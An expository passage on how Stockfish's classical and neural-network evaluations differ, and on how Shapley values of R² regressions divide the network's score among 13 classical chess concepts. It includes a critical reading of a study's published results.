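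Some players missed the hand-written evaluation for more than its strength. In the thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, amchess argued that its terms corresponded to the positional factors of Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion. Another poster had never heard anyone call the hand-written evaluation "human-like" and thought it had always led to typical computer play. Using the terms as human concepts assumes that amchess is at least partly right.

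### One position with three scores

In June 2021 the developers improved Stockfish's diagnostic display. Their change note, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), includes an example that uses the Stockfish 14 network, before the changes in 14.1.

Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight. White has five pawns and Black has six, including passed pawns on b5 and h4. White's queen is deep in Black's position on d8, and it is Black's turn. The display gives three scores in pawns, all from White's point of view:

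| Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|
| Classical | −1.00 |
| Network | +1.54 |
| Final | +2.38 |

The classical evaluation has Black ahead by a pawn, while the network has White ahead by one and a half.

The classical score combines a middlegame total of −1.03 with an endgame total of −2.14. Only two knights and some pawns have left the board, so the middlegame total gets about 98% of the weight. The weighted average is about −1.05, which the code rounds towards zero to −1.00.

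The network's score is the sum of two parts, one from a direct path and one from the later layers. The position has 25 pieces, so the program uses bucket 6. There, the direct path gives +0.57 and the later layers give −2.12, both from Black's point of view. The total is −1.54 after rounding, or +1.54 for White.

The two evaluators can be compared part by part, with the classical terms at their middlegame values:

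| From White's point of view | Material | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | −0.94 | −0.09 | −1.03 |
| Network | −0.57 | +2.12 | +1.54 |

Both evaluators score Black slightly ahead on material (the classical figure includes imbalance), so their totals differ mainly because of the rest of the position. In the classical evaluation, White's advantages in mobility (+0.83) and space (+0.37) roughly cancel Black's in passed pawns (−0.79) and threats (−0.46). The network gives White an advantage of more than two pawns for features that the display doesn't name. The evaluators use different scales, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a difference in scale wouldn't make one total negative and the other positive.

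The same display also estimates each piece's value by removing the piece and re-evaluating the position, but this doesn't connect the score to concepts such as mobility either.

Stockfish gets the final score of +2.38 by adjusting the network's score in several steps, which other change notes and the code from that time help to reconstruct. The classical score plays no part in this calculation.

When both sides have equal pieces apart from pawns, the program gives the positional part slightly more weight. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210522-1909* (2021) gives the weights as 121 for material and 135 for the positional part, instead of 128 for each. In this position the result is

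(121 × (−0.57) + 135 × 2.12) / 128 = +1.70

Next, the program multiplies the score by a factor that depends on how much material is left. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20211121-2018* (2021) describes a factor between 1.8 in the early middlegame and 0.9 in pure endgames. It also reduces the score as the game approaches the 50-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The example position is 11 half-moves into that count, which lowers the score by about 11%. To reach +2.38, the factor for material must be about 1.57:

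1.70 × 1.57 × 0.89 = 2.38

That is a reasonable value for a position with most of the pieces still on the board.

The multiplication affects how Stockfish plays. If White's network score is +1.00 and stays there after several trades, the final score might fall from +1.50 to +1.00, so the search will prefer to keep the pieces on the board. The developers intended this effect. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200927-0624* (2020) describes an early version of the factor as a change "to keep more material".

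The choice between +1.54 and +2.38 matters for an attribution because the final score includes hand-written rules about material and the 50-move rule. A study that used the final score would explain those rules along with the network.

### The network in current versions

Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is the newest version. Its network still estimates a position's score without searching, but its input now includes more than the placement of the pieces.

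Stockfish 18 made the biggest change for the study of concepts by adding "threat inputs" to the network. Sylwy explains in the November 2025 TalkChess thread *Stockfish TI is coming* that these inputs directly encode which pieces attack and defend each other. In 14.1, the network had to compute this from the squares the pieces stood on. Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, which had gained up to 46 over version 17.

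The training data has changed too. The developers trained Stockfish 18 on over 100 billion positions of Leela data. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all of which they had rescored with a strong Leela network.

From version 16.1 to 18, Stockfish also had a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. The developers removed it in May 2026. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) mentions a fortress (a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely) that Stockfish misjudged because the large material difference sent every position to the small network.

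Researchers could still repeat the 2023 study using the network's scores from Stockfish 19, but they would need version 16 or earlier to calculate the 13 classical terms. The terms depend only on the position, so they don't have to come from the same program as the score. Version 15.1 redefined the centipawn, so the researchers would also have to put the scores on a common scale before comparing their sizes.

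If a concept probe finds threats in the 14.1 network, the network must have learned to combine piece positions into something like a threat. The same finding in version 19 would be much less surprising, because attacks are already in the inputs. However, the classical threats term is more specific than these inputs, because it rewards only particular attacks. The pawn-pair inputs may likewise make it less surprising to find concepts such as doubled and connected pawns.

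Shapley values are less affected, because they are calculated from only the network's score and the values of the concepts. A large share for threats would still mean that the concept helps account for the score, whether the network computed the threats itself or received them as inputs. The new training data could make agreement with the classical terms more informative. Leela was trained without Stockfish's formula, so a network trained on Leela's scores has had less exposure to that formula.

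## How Shapley values divide an evaluation among concepts

The terms of Stockfish's classical evaluation overlap, and the network has no terms. Dividing either score among chess concepts therefore requires a rule for sharing credit between concepts that contain some of the same information. Pálsson and Björnsson used the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and then split what they earn.

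### An average over all orders

A cooperative game has a set of players and a function *v* that gives the worth of every coalition, or group of players. The empty coalition is worth 0. If players join one at a time, a player's marginal contribution is how much the coalition's worth changes when that player joins, which can depend on who has already joined. The Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution over all possible joining orders.

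With *n* players there are *n*! orders, but a contribution depends only on which players came earlier, whatever order they came in. The average is therefore equal to a shorter sum over coalitions:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S ranges over every coalition without player *i*, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the players in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

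The Shapley value has four properties:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if a third game's worths are the sums of the worths in two others, a player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

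No other rule has all four properties. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that this uniqueness depends on all four, since dropping symmetry, the null player or additivity would allow other rules.

### Concepts as players

To turn an evaluation into a game, treat the concepts as the players and let a coalition's worth be the R² of a linear regression that uses only those concepts. For each coalition, the regression looks for the constant and weights that best predict the engine's score from the chosen concepts, in the sense of making the squared errors as small as possible. Its R² is then

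R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the scores)

The empty coalition always predicts the average score, so its R² is 0. The full coalition is the linear surrogate model with every concept.

Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, proposed this game for regressions with strongly correlated variables, where older methods could give a useful variable a negative contribution. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces the calculation itself to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold and lists several later reinventions. Pintér, in *Regression games*, notes that Chevan and Sutherland published it in 1991 without recognising it as the Shapley value.

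Suppose R² is 0.40 for concept A alone, 0.20 for concept B alone and 0.50 for both together. There are two possible orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.15. Their separate R² values add up to 0.60, which is 0.10 more than their joint R², because A and B partly explain the same variation. The Shapley value subtracts half of this overlap from each.

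Every row of the table adds up to 0.50. With any number of concepts, the contributions in each order add up to the R² of the full model, because R² starts at 0 with no concepts and reaches the full model's value once all of them are included. Readers can therefore use efficiency to check published results. If a list of Shapley values doesn't add up to the R² of the full regression, apart from rounding, either the calculation contains a mistake or the values and the R² come from different models.

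The values also can't be negative, because adding a concept to a least-squares regression never makes the fit worse on the same data. The regression can always give the new concept a weight of zero. *qshap* (2026), which describes a fast way to calculate such values for models made of decision trees, can therefore take their square roots to put them on a more familiar scale, comparable to a correlation coefficient. On this scale, A's 0.35 becomes 0.59.

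A concept can earn credit even if it predicts nothing by itself. Pintér gives an example with three variables:

| Variables in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| First | 0 |
| Second | 0.250 |
| Third | 0.333 |
| First and second | 0.333 |
| First and third | 0.333 |
| Second and third | 0.375 |
| All three | 0.400 |

The Shapley values are 0.022, 0.168 and 0.210. The first variable is uncorrelated with the outcome, but it correlates with the second and helps the regression cancel the part of the second that is unrelated to the outcome.

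All these figures are global: they describe a whole set of positions, not the score of any one of them.

### The value as a share of the variance

If the concepts don't correlate with each other, the Shapley value has a simple formula. Suppose the score is an exact weighted sum,

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

and every pair of concepts has zero correlation. The variance of the score is then the sum of the separate variances, w₁²Var(c₁) + w₂²Var(c₂) and so on.

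A regression on only some of these concepts gives each of them its true weight, since none of them can stand in for a missing one. Its R² is the sum of their variances divided by the variance of the score. A concept therefore adds the same amount in every order, and its Shapley value is

φ(i) = wᵢ² Var(cᵢ) / Var(score)

In the classical evaluation all the weights are 1, so a term's value would be its variance as a share of the score's variance.

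Unlike a weight, this share doesn't depend on how the developers scaled the term, because rescaling a term and adjusting its weight to match doesn't change the squared weight times the variance. Multiplying the whole score by a constant doesn't change the share either, so shares can be compared even when the two evaluators use different centipawn scales.

The share does depend on how much a concept varies in the chosen positions. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 300 centipawns for material and 100 for king safety, king safety had 10% of the variance. With the same evaluator and the same weight, a set of sharper positions might have a standard deviation of 200 for king safety and still 300 for material. The share of king safety then rises to 40,000 / 130,000, or 31%.

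### What correlation changes

The terms in Stockfish do correlate. For two correlated concepts, Grömping derives how much of the variance each one receives. With weights of 1, the first concept gets

V₁ + C + ½ (V₂ − V₁) ρ²

where V₁ and V₂ are the two variances, C is the covariance and ρ is the correlation. Each concept keeps its own variance and gets half of the joint part, which is 2C. The last piece moves some credit from the concept with the larger variance to the one with the smaller, and it moves more as the correlation gets stronger. When two concepts correlate almost perfectly, they get almost equal shares.

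Winnable is an interesting case, because it often reduces the advantage that the other terms have given one side. Suppose the other 12 terms together have a standard deviation of 300, winnable has one of 100, and the correlation between them is −0.5. The covariance is −15,000, so the variance of the score is 90,000 + 10,000 − 30,000 = 70,000. Winnable receives

10,000 − 15,000 + ½ × 80,000 × 0.25 = 5,000

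which is 7% of 70,000. The other terms get 93%.

There is another reasonable way to divide the same variance. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) considers a game in which a coalition's worth is the variance of the sum of its members. Each concept's Shapley value is then its covariance with the total. Winnable would get 10,000 − 15,000 = −5,000, or −7%, and the other terms would get 107%. Winnable's share is negative here because it brings the scores closer together. Its share is positive in the R² game because it still helps to predict the score.

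The difference also affects how a program should calculate R² for a coalition. Fitting the full regression once and then leaving concepts out without changing the remaining weights produces the covariance version, including the negative values. The R² game requires a new regression for every coalition. *Beyond Additivity* (Jialai She, 2025) describes refitting as the approach of Lipovetsky and Conklin, whom *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* cites for its Shapley values. Pálsson describes the sampling method more generally, as starting from a baseline such as all zeros and adding one feature at a time. That description could fit either version, so anyone repeating the study would need to check this step in its published code.

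### Estimating the values from random orders

Thirteen concepts can join in 13! orders, or about 6.2 billion. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, estimate the average from a random sample of orders, and Pálsson and Björnsson used their method. *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, a set of lecture slides, gives it in three steps, which for the R² game are:

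1. Draw *m* random orders of the concepts, allowing repeats.
2. Go through each order from the beginning, adding one concept at a time. After each addition, fit the regression and record how much R² has risen.
3. For each concept, average the *m* recorded rises.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, and it approaches the true value as *m* grows. Its standard error is σ / √m, where σ is the standard deviation of the concept's contributions across all orders. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many orders. In the two-concept example, A adds 0.40 in half of the orders and 0.30 in the other half, so σ is 0.05. With 100 random orders, the standard error is 0.005, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.01 on either side of the estimate.

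If the Shapley values of all the concepts are estimated from the same random orders, the estimates add up exactly to the full R², because the contributions within each order do. Sampling error affects only how the R² is divided among the concepts.

For a game this small, sampling isn't necessary. Thirteen concepts have only 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets, and each concept's Shapley value is a weighted average of 4,096 marginal contributions. The program doesn't need to go back to the 100,000 positions each time either. It can calculate the correlations once and then find R² for any subset from

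R² = rᵀ C⁻¹ r

where *r* lists the correlations of the chosen concepts with the score and *C* contains their correlations with each other. An ordinary computer can do this for all 8,192 subsets in seconds.

Sampling can take more work than evaluating every subset. If a concept adds between 0.30 and 0.60 depending on the order, σ could be as high as 0.15, and a 95% margin of 0.01 could then take 865 orders. At 13 regressions per order, that is 11,245 regressions, unless the program stores and reuses the results for repeated subsets. Sampling becomes useful with many more concepts, since forty, for example, would have about a trillion subsets.

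Even exact Shapley values would be uncertain because they depend on which positions are sampled. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, derive confidence intervals for this sampling error. They use the intervals to compare models of Australian house prices and find significant differences in how variables contribute to models with about the same R². With 100,000 positions, such intervals should be narrow, although positions from the same game resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of independent positions.

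### Credit for concepts that the evaluator doesn't use

The null-player property guarantees a Shapley value of zero only for a concept that never improves any regression in the R² game. A concept that the evaluator does not use can still receive credit, because it can improve some regressions by standing in for a concept that the evaluator does use.

A hypothetical evaluator counts only material. Mobility has a 0.6 correlation with material, because a side with more pieces usually attacks more squares. A regression on mobility alone has an R² of 0.6² = 0.36, but mobility adds nothing once material is in the regression. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.36 and 0, which is 0.18, and material gets the remaining 0.82.

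Several statisticians consider this a serious defect. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) rejects a related Shapley measure partly for this reason. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) accepts Shapley values as valid importance measures when inputs are correlated, but calls the credit for such stand-ins undesirable.

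Grömping replies that it depends on the question. For pure prediction, a variable with a weight of zero is useless once the others are available, so a share of zero would be reasonable. But a variable may also affect the outcome through other variables. Suppose an evaluator counted only attacked squares. Material would have a weight of zero, yet extra pieces account for many of the extra attacked squares, so it would be odd to give material no credit. The credit for mobility is harder to defend in the evaluator that counts only material. A regression can't distinguish the two cases, and Grömping regards sharing credit as a precaution against this uncertainty.

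Statisticians who want unused variables (those with a weight of zero) to get a share of zero can use Feldman's "proportional marginal variance decomposition". It also averages over orders, but counts orders more heavily when the strong variables come first. In Grömping's simulations, its shares varied distinctly more than those from the ordinary average when the variables were positively correlated. Grömping suggests that calculating both and comparing them can be instructive.

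A positive Shapley value for mobility shows that mobility helps to predict the network's score, but the score could depend on mobility itself or on something that tends to accompany it. This problem is serious for the network but limited for the classical evaluation, since the code shows that every term has a weight of 1. Winnable is especially prone to the problem because the code calculates it from the total of the other terms. It could therefore receive a share of the score from almost any evaluator that usually agrees with the classical one about who is ahead.

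More recently, Jialai She objected to R² games in particular. In simulations with correlated variables, or with variables that had no effect, the R² of a group of variables was far from the sum of their individual contributions, even after allowing for noise. The proposed correction looks for a transformation of R² that makes the contributions add up, and in the same calculation limits how many variables can get credit. In a dataset on prostate cancer, ordinary Shapley values ranked one clinical variable third, with more than 10% of the total importance. After the correction its share was almost zero, consistent with standard tests in which it added little to the other variables.

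The objection is partly sound. The shares of two concepts don't add up to the R² of a regression on those two alone, and even a single concept's share can differ from its R² alone. B, for example, has a share of 0.15 and an R² of 0.20. But Shapley's rule applies to any cooperative game, whether or not the worths are additive, and its additivity property is only about combining games. The prostate example raises the earlier disagreement again, because the tests measure what a variable adds when all the others are present, while the Shapley value also counts what it adds when some are missing.

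### Splitting a theme into several concepts

The choice of players affects the result as well. Kumar and colleagues show this with an exact copy of a variable. Add a concept C to the earlier example that always has the same value as B. No regression improves, and the full R² is still 0.50, but the Shapley values change:

| Players | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.350 | 0.150 | – |
| A, B and the copy C | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

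B now looks much less important. However, B and C together receive 0.167, which is more than B received alone. A has therefore lost credit only because the same information appears twice.

Several of Stockfish's terms are closely related, though no two are identical. Material and imbalance both depend on the number of pieces. Passed pawns have their own term, while doubled and isolated pawns share one. Dividing the code into different terms would change the table of importance even if every score stayed the same.

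One remedy is to group related concepts and treat each group as a single player. Pintér's definition of a regression game allows for such "super players". For example, material and imbalance could always enter the regression together and get one joint value. The researcher still has to decide which concepts belong together. Pálsson and Björnsson made a similar decision elsewhere in their study. When they added simple concepts, such as the number of each kind of piece, they left out material and imbalance so that two features wouldn't represent the same thing.

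### Extreme scores and the choice of positions

R² measures squared differences, so a few very large scores can dominate it. Suppose that in 98% of positions the scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 centipawns, and that in the other 2% one side is a queen ahead and the score is +1,000 or −1,000. The ordinary positions contribute 0.98 × 10,000 = 9,800 to the variance, and the lopsided ones contribute 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000. About two thirds of the variance that the Shapley values divide up would then come from the 2% of positions that any player can judge by counting the pieces.

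The classical code adds to this effect because it skips most of its terms when one side is far ahead. These terms may therefore explain nothing in the positions that count most towards R².

McGrath and colleagues minimised absolute errors in their study of AlphaZero because squared errors seemed to make the estimated piece values too low. Pálsson and Björnsson tried both measures and found slightly lower piece values with squared errors, but the same pattern of differences between the two evaluators. This is reassuring about the surrogate model's weights, but it doesn't settle how the Shapley values would change, since they still divide R².

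A more direct test would be to convert the scores into winning chances before fitting the regressions. With Lichess's formula, +100 becomes about 59% and +1,000 about 97.5%. Measured from 50%, the larger advantage is about five times the smaller one instead of ten times, and the ratio of their squares falls from 100 to about 27. But a winning chance isn't a sum of the 13 terms, so even the classical evaluation would have an R² below 1, and the comparison would lose its exact reference case.

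The choice of positions matters less for comparing the two evaluators than for ranking the concepts within one of them. Take the uncorrelated case again and divide a concept's share of the network's score by its share of the classical score. The variance of the concept cancels out, which leaves

w² × Var(classical score) / Var(network score)

where *w* is the concept's weight in the linear model of the network. The two variances are the same for every concept. If this ratio is lower for king safety than for passed pawns, the reason must be the weights, and the number of exposed kings in the dataset doesn't come into it. With correlated concepts the cancellation is only approximate. The weights can also change with the dataset, because a straight-line model of a curved function depends on where it is fitted.

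### Which critiques of SHAP apply

Most criticism of Shapley explanations concerns SHAP, a popular tool for explaining single predictions. In SHAP's game, the players are the model's inputs, and a coalition's worth is the model's average output when the inputs in the coalition keep their actual values and the others vary.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that this game can give misleading Shapley values even when they are calculated exactly. One of their examples is a classifier with three yes-or-no inputs. If the first input is 1, the output equals the second input; otherwise it equals the third. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the output is 0 whatever the third input is, so the third input is irrelevant to this prediction. But if the third input is 1, its Shapley value is 1/8, because it would have mattered if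 the first input had been 0. In other examples, an input that does determine the output gets a value of zero.

Later work by the same group keeps the Shapley value but changes how a coalition's worth is defined. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problems solely to SHAP's definition. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, review a replacement in which a coalition is worth 1 if fixing its inputs guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. They estimate the resulting Shapley values with the sampling method of Castro, Gómez and Tejada. They then compare the rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and is weighted towards the top few inputs. The average overlap was 0.84 on one small dataset and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits.

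This critique doesn't apply directly to the R² game, which has no single prediction to explain and doesn't use SHAP's definition of worth. In the example, the third input affects the output in many other cases, so a measure of importance over the whole dataset should give it some credit. But we can still learn from the critique that the choice of game matters at least as much as the four properties.

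Kumar and colleagues describe a dilemma for methods like SHAP. If the missing inputs keep their usual relationship to the known ones, inputs the model doesn't use can get credit through correlation. If they vary independently, the model has to evaluate combinations that never occur, and the explanation depends on its outputs for them. The R² game has only the first problem. Every regression uses real positions with their real scores, so the network never has to evaluate a position in which king safety has changed but winnable, which depends on it, has not.

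They also question the additivity property, which a game-theory textbook calls "mathematically convenient", because it is hard to say what the sum of two games means for an explanation. Pintér avoids this problem for regressions by replacing additivity with the requirement that a variable which contributes more in one regression than in another must also get a higher value there. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies this requirement together with efficiency and equal treatment of equivalent variables.

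Their objection about interactions is harder to answer. They consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero, and show that SHAP's game gives all the inputs equal credit however large or small they are. A linear R² game does worse because none of the inputs correlates with the product, so every regression has an R² of 0 and there is no credit to divide. If the network multiplies two concepts in this way, for example by counting an attack on the king only when enough pieces support it, the linear model misses some or all of the effect. The missed part ends up in the unexplained part of the score, along with anything else that affects the network's evaluation but isn't covered by a listed concept.

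Finally, Kumar and colleagues doubt that people understand these values well enough to use them. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Players could also misread shares of R². A small share for king safety might mean that Stockfish gives little weight to exposed kings, but it could equally mean that few kings in the dataset were exposed, or that the network evaluates king safety in a way that the classical term doesn't capture.

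## What the attribution found for the two evaluators

Material accounts for more of the score than any other concept in both of Stockfish's evaluators, according to the Shapley values in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. The largest proportional difference between the evaluators is in king safety, which accounts for 8.6% of the variation in the classical scores and 1.9% in the network's. However, the study gives two incompatible figures for how much of the network's score the concepts explain, and some of its conclusions depend on which figure is right.

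### A surrogate for each evaluator

Pálsson and Björnsson drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset that Leela Chess Zero had generated and that Stockfish's developers listed as good training data. For each position, they recorded the 13 classical terms and two static scores from Stockfish 14.1, one classical and one from the network. They fitted a linear surrogate model to each score by least squares, with the 13 terms as the concepts, and estimated the concepts' Shapley values by sampling.

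Some of these positions may have been in the network's training data. In June 2021, two months before the developers trained the network in 14.1, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish's newest network had been trained on Leela's data. An overlap matters little here, because the study doesn't test how well the network scores new positions. But the results describe the network on the kind of positions it was trained on. Amateur games, with more blunders and more exposed kings, could give different shares.

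The surrogate for the classical score has an R² of 0.999, which had to be close to 1 because the classical score is the sum of the same 13 terms. The remaining 0.001 is probably due partly to rounding and partly to endings in which a specialised function replaces the sum. The fit is a useful check that the researchers extracted the terms correctly.

For the network, R² is only 0.497. The paper calls this relatively low fidelity and a sign of "considerable disagreement between the two models". In the later thesis, Pálsson uses the same result, rounded to 50%, to argue that the network contains a substantial amount of knowledge that people can explain. Both descriptions are fair, since half of the variation is a lot to explain with 13 numbers, but the other half remains unexplained.

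Tactics are a likely reason for the poor fit. *asot natural abstractions and alphazero* discusses an attempt by McGrath and colleagues to predict Stockfish's classical score from the activations inside AlphaZero's network. The largest errors were often in positions where one side could simply capture a queen. The classical score still counted the queen, because Stockfish handles captures in its search. A difference in scale can't be the reason for the poor fit, because R² would still be 1 if the network's score were always half the classical score.

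Stockfish's own network was trained on the results of searches, so it should often give such a queen a lower value as well. A few positions like this can lower R² a lot. Suppose the network's scores have a variance of 100,000, and in 3% of positions they differ from the surrogate's prediction by 900 centipawns because a queen is about to be captured. These positions alone add 0.03 × 900² = 24,300 to the average squared error, which lowers R² by about 0.24, even if the two evaluators agree completely about the other 97%.

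### The 13 Shapley values

The table below gives the study's values, starting with the concept that counts most in the classical evaluation:

| Concept | Classical | Network | Network ÷ classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 0.719 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 1.269 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.226 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.524 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 1.234 |
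| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.642 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.365 |
| Rooks | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.385 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.244 |
| Pawns | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.337 |
| Bishops | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.508 |
| Knights | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.466 |
| Queens | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.318 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 0.749 | |

The original table includes the ratios but not the sums. The ratios come from unrounded values, so they differ slightly from ratios calculated from the first two columns.

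Material and winnable dominate both columns. The last seven concepts together account for 1.3% of the variation in the network's scores and 3.8% in the classical scores. Concepts with small shares can still matter in play. A knight on a strong square may decide which of two moves is better, even if knights account for almost none of the variation across 100,000 positions, most of which differ far more in material.

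Pálsson and Björnsson conclude from the table that material has the most influence on both evaluators, "followed by Winnable and Passed Pawns", and that the latter two influence the network more than the classical evaluation. They also conclude that king safety, as the classical code computes it, isn't very useful to the network, which has presumably learned a better way to evaluate it. In their closing summary, they add that the network puts less weight on material and more on dynamic concepts such as passed pawns.

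The ranking is right for the network but not for the classical evaluation, where passed pawns (0.045) are fifth, behind both king safety (0.086) and imbalance (0.076). This is easy to overlook because the study's table follows the network's order. The correct ranking shows a larger difference between the evaluators. King safety drops from third in the classical evaluation to sixth in the network, while passed pawns rise from fifth to third.

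The paper doesn't give the number of random orders or any margins of error for these values. This matters near the bottom of the table, where concepts differ by a thousandth or two, but hardly matters for a gap as large as the one in king safety.

### The network's column adds up to too much

The efficiency property requires the Shapley values of all the concepts to add up to the R² of the regression that contains them all. The values in the classical column meet this requirement, with a sum of 1.000 and an R² of 0.999. The network's values add up to 0.749, but the R² reported for its surrogate is 0.497. Its values for material and winnable alone add up to 0.599, which is more than that R².

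Several simple explanations fail:

- Rounding 13 values to three decimals can change their sum by at most 0.0065.
- Sampling error cancels out of the sum if all the values come from the same random orders.
- Overfitting is negligible with 13 concepts and 100,000 positions, so it makes almost no difference whether the researchers measured R² on the fitted positions or on new ones.
- The two figures aren't the same quantity on different scales, since the square root of 0.497 is 0.705.

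A less obvious possible explanation is the all-zeros baseline that Pálsson mentions in the thesis. If the program kept the full regression's weights and set the missing concepts to zero, the empty coalition would predict the regression's constant instead of the average score. Its R² could then be negative, which would make the contributions add up to more than the full R². But to turn 0.497 into 0.749, the constant would have to be half a standard deviation from the network's average score. The classical column, produced by the same procedure, shows no visible gap between the sum of the contributions and the full R², and the corresponding distance there can be at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. It is unlikely that the concepts' averages would cancel out for the classical evaluator but not for the network.

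Neither the paper nor the thesis chapter that summarises it comments on the difference. The thesis links to a public repository with the code for all its papers, so anyone can rerun the regression to find out which figure is right.

Until then, any explanation is conjecture. Perhaps the two figures come from different fits. The researchers might have calculated the table after removing some positions, such as those with extreme scores. Or they might have made the chart showing 0.497 with their alternative method, which minimises absolute errors and so gives a lower R² than least squares on the same data. The classical column can't settle which, because an exact sum fits almost perfectly whichever positions or method the researchers use.

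### Three ways to compare the columns

The mismatch affects the comparison between the evaluators. The table below shows the network's values as published, scaled down to add up to 0.497, and divided by their sum to add up to 1. The scaling assumes that the proportions between the concepts are right.

| Concept | Network, as published | Network, if R² is 0.497 | Network, share of the explained part | Classical |
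|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.273 | 0.550 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.073 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.086 |
| The other seven | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Sum | 0.749 | 0.497 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The published values measure how much of all the variation in a score each concept accounts for. Passed pawns account for more of the variation in the network's score than in the classical evaluation's, 0.055 against 0.045. But if the correct total is 0.497, the network's figure falls to 0.036 and the order reverses. The order also reverses for winnable. So the paper's claim that both concepts are more important for the network may not hold for the whole score.

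Each concept's share of the explained part is the fraction it contributes to the variation that the 13 concepts together can explain. These shares are better for comparing the evaluators' priorities, because the part of the network's score that no concept covers doesn't lower them. They also don't depend on whether the total is 0.749 or 0.497.

If a network's score were the classical score plus unrelated noise, every published value would shrink by the same factor, and a reader might conclude that material, king safety and everything else had less weight in the network. Dividing each value by the sum of the values would cancel that factor and give the same shares as for the classical score. For the real network, the common factor would be 0.749. Material's ratio is 0.719, so most of its apparent drop comes from the part of the score that the concepts don't explain. As a share of what the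 concepts do explain, material falls only from 57.3% to 55.0%.

Only winnable and passed pawns have ratios above 0.749. King safety has the lowest ratio, with less than a third of its classical share.

Unequal weights in the surrogate for the network would produce gaps like these. If the concepts were uncorrelated, each ratio would be proportional to the square of the concept's weight in that surrogate. King safety's ratio is 0.18 times that of passed pawns, so its weight would be about 0.4 times theirs, whereas both weights are 1 in the classical evaluation. The concepts do correlate, so this estimate is rough.

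### A smaller coefficient and a larger share for winnable

Pálsson and Björnsson found that the surrogates' coefficients for the two evaluators differed most for winnable, space and king safety, and were lower for the network for all three. The network's Shapley values in the table are also lower for space and king safety, but its value for winnable is higher, which seems to contradict the coefficient.

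The reason is that winnable depends on the total of the other 12 terms. It usually reduces the leading side's advantage, often by more when the lead is bigger. Suppose White has a queen, Black has two bishops and no queen, and there are pawns on both flanks. The 2022 code multiplies White's endgame total by (37 + 3 × 2) / 64, or about 0.67. Before any other adjustment, a total of +1,000 becomes +672, so winnable is −328. Anyone who knew only that winnable was −328 could guess that White was far ahead.

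A regression can also infer the score from winnable. When winnable enters before the other concepts, it predicts the score as a proxy for the total, with a negative coefficient. When it enters last, it adds only the information the others lack. The Shapley value averages over both cases, while the coefficient in the full regression reflects only the second.

This can make the share rise as the coefficient falls. Take the earlier example again, with standard deviations of 300 for the other 12 terms together and 100 for winnable, and a correlation of −0.5. The score is now the other terms plus winnable times its coefficient:

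| Coefficient of winnable | R² of winnable alone | R² added by winnable after the others | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.107 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.129 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.004 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.125 |

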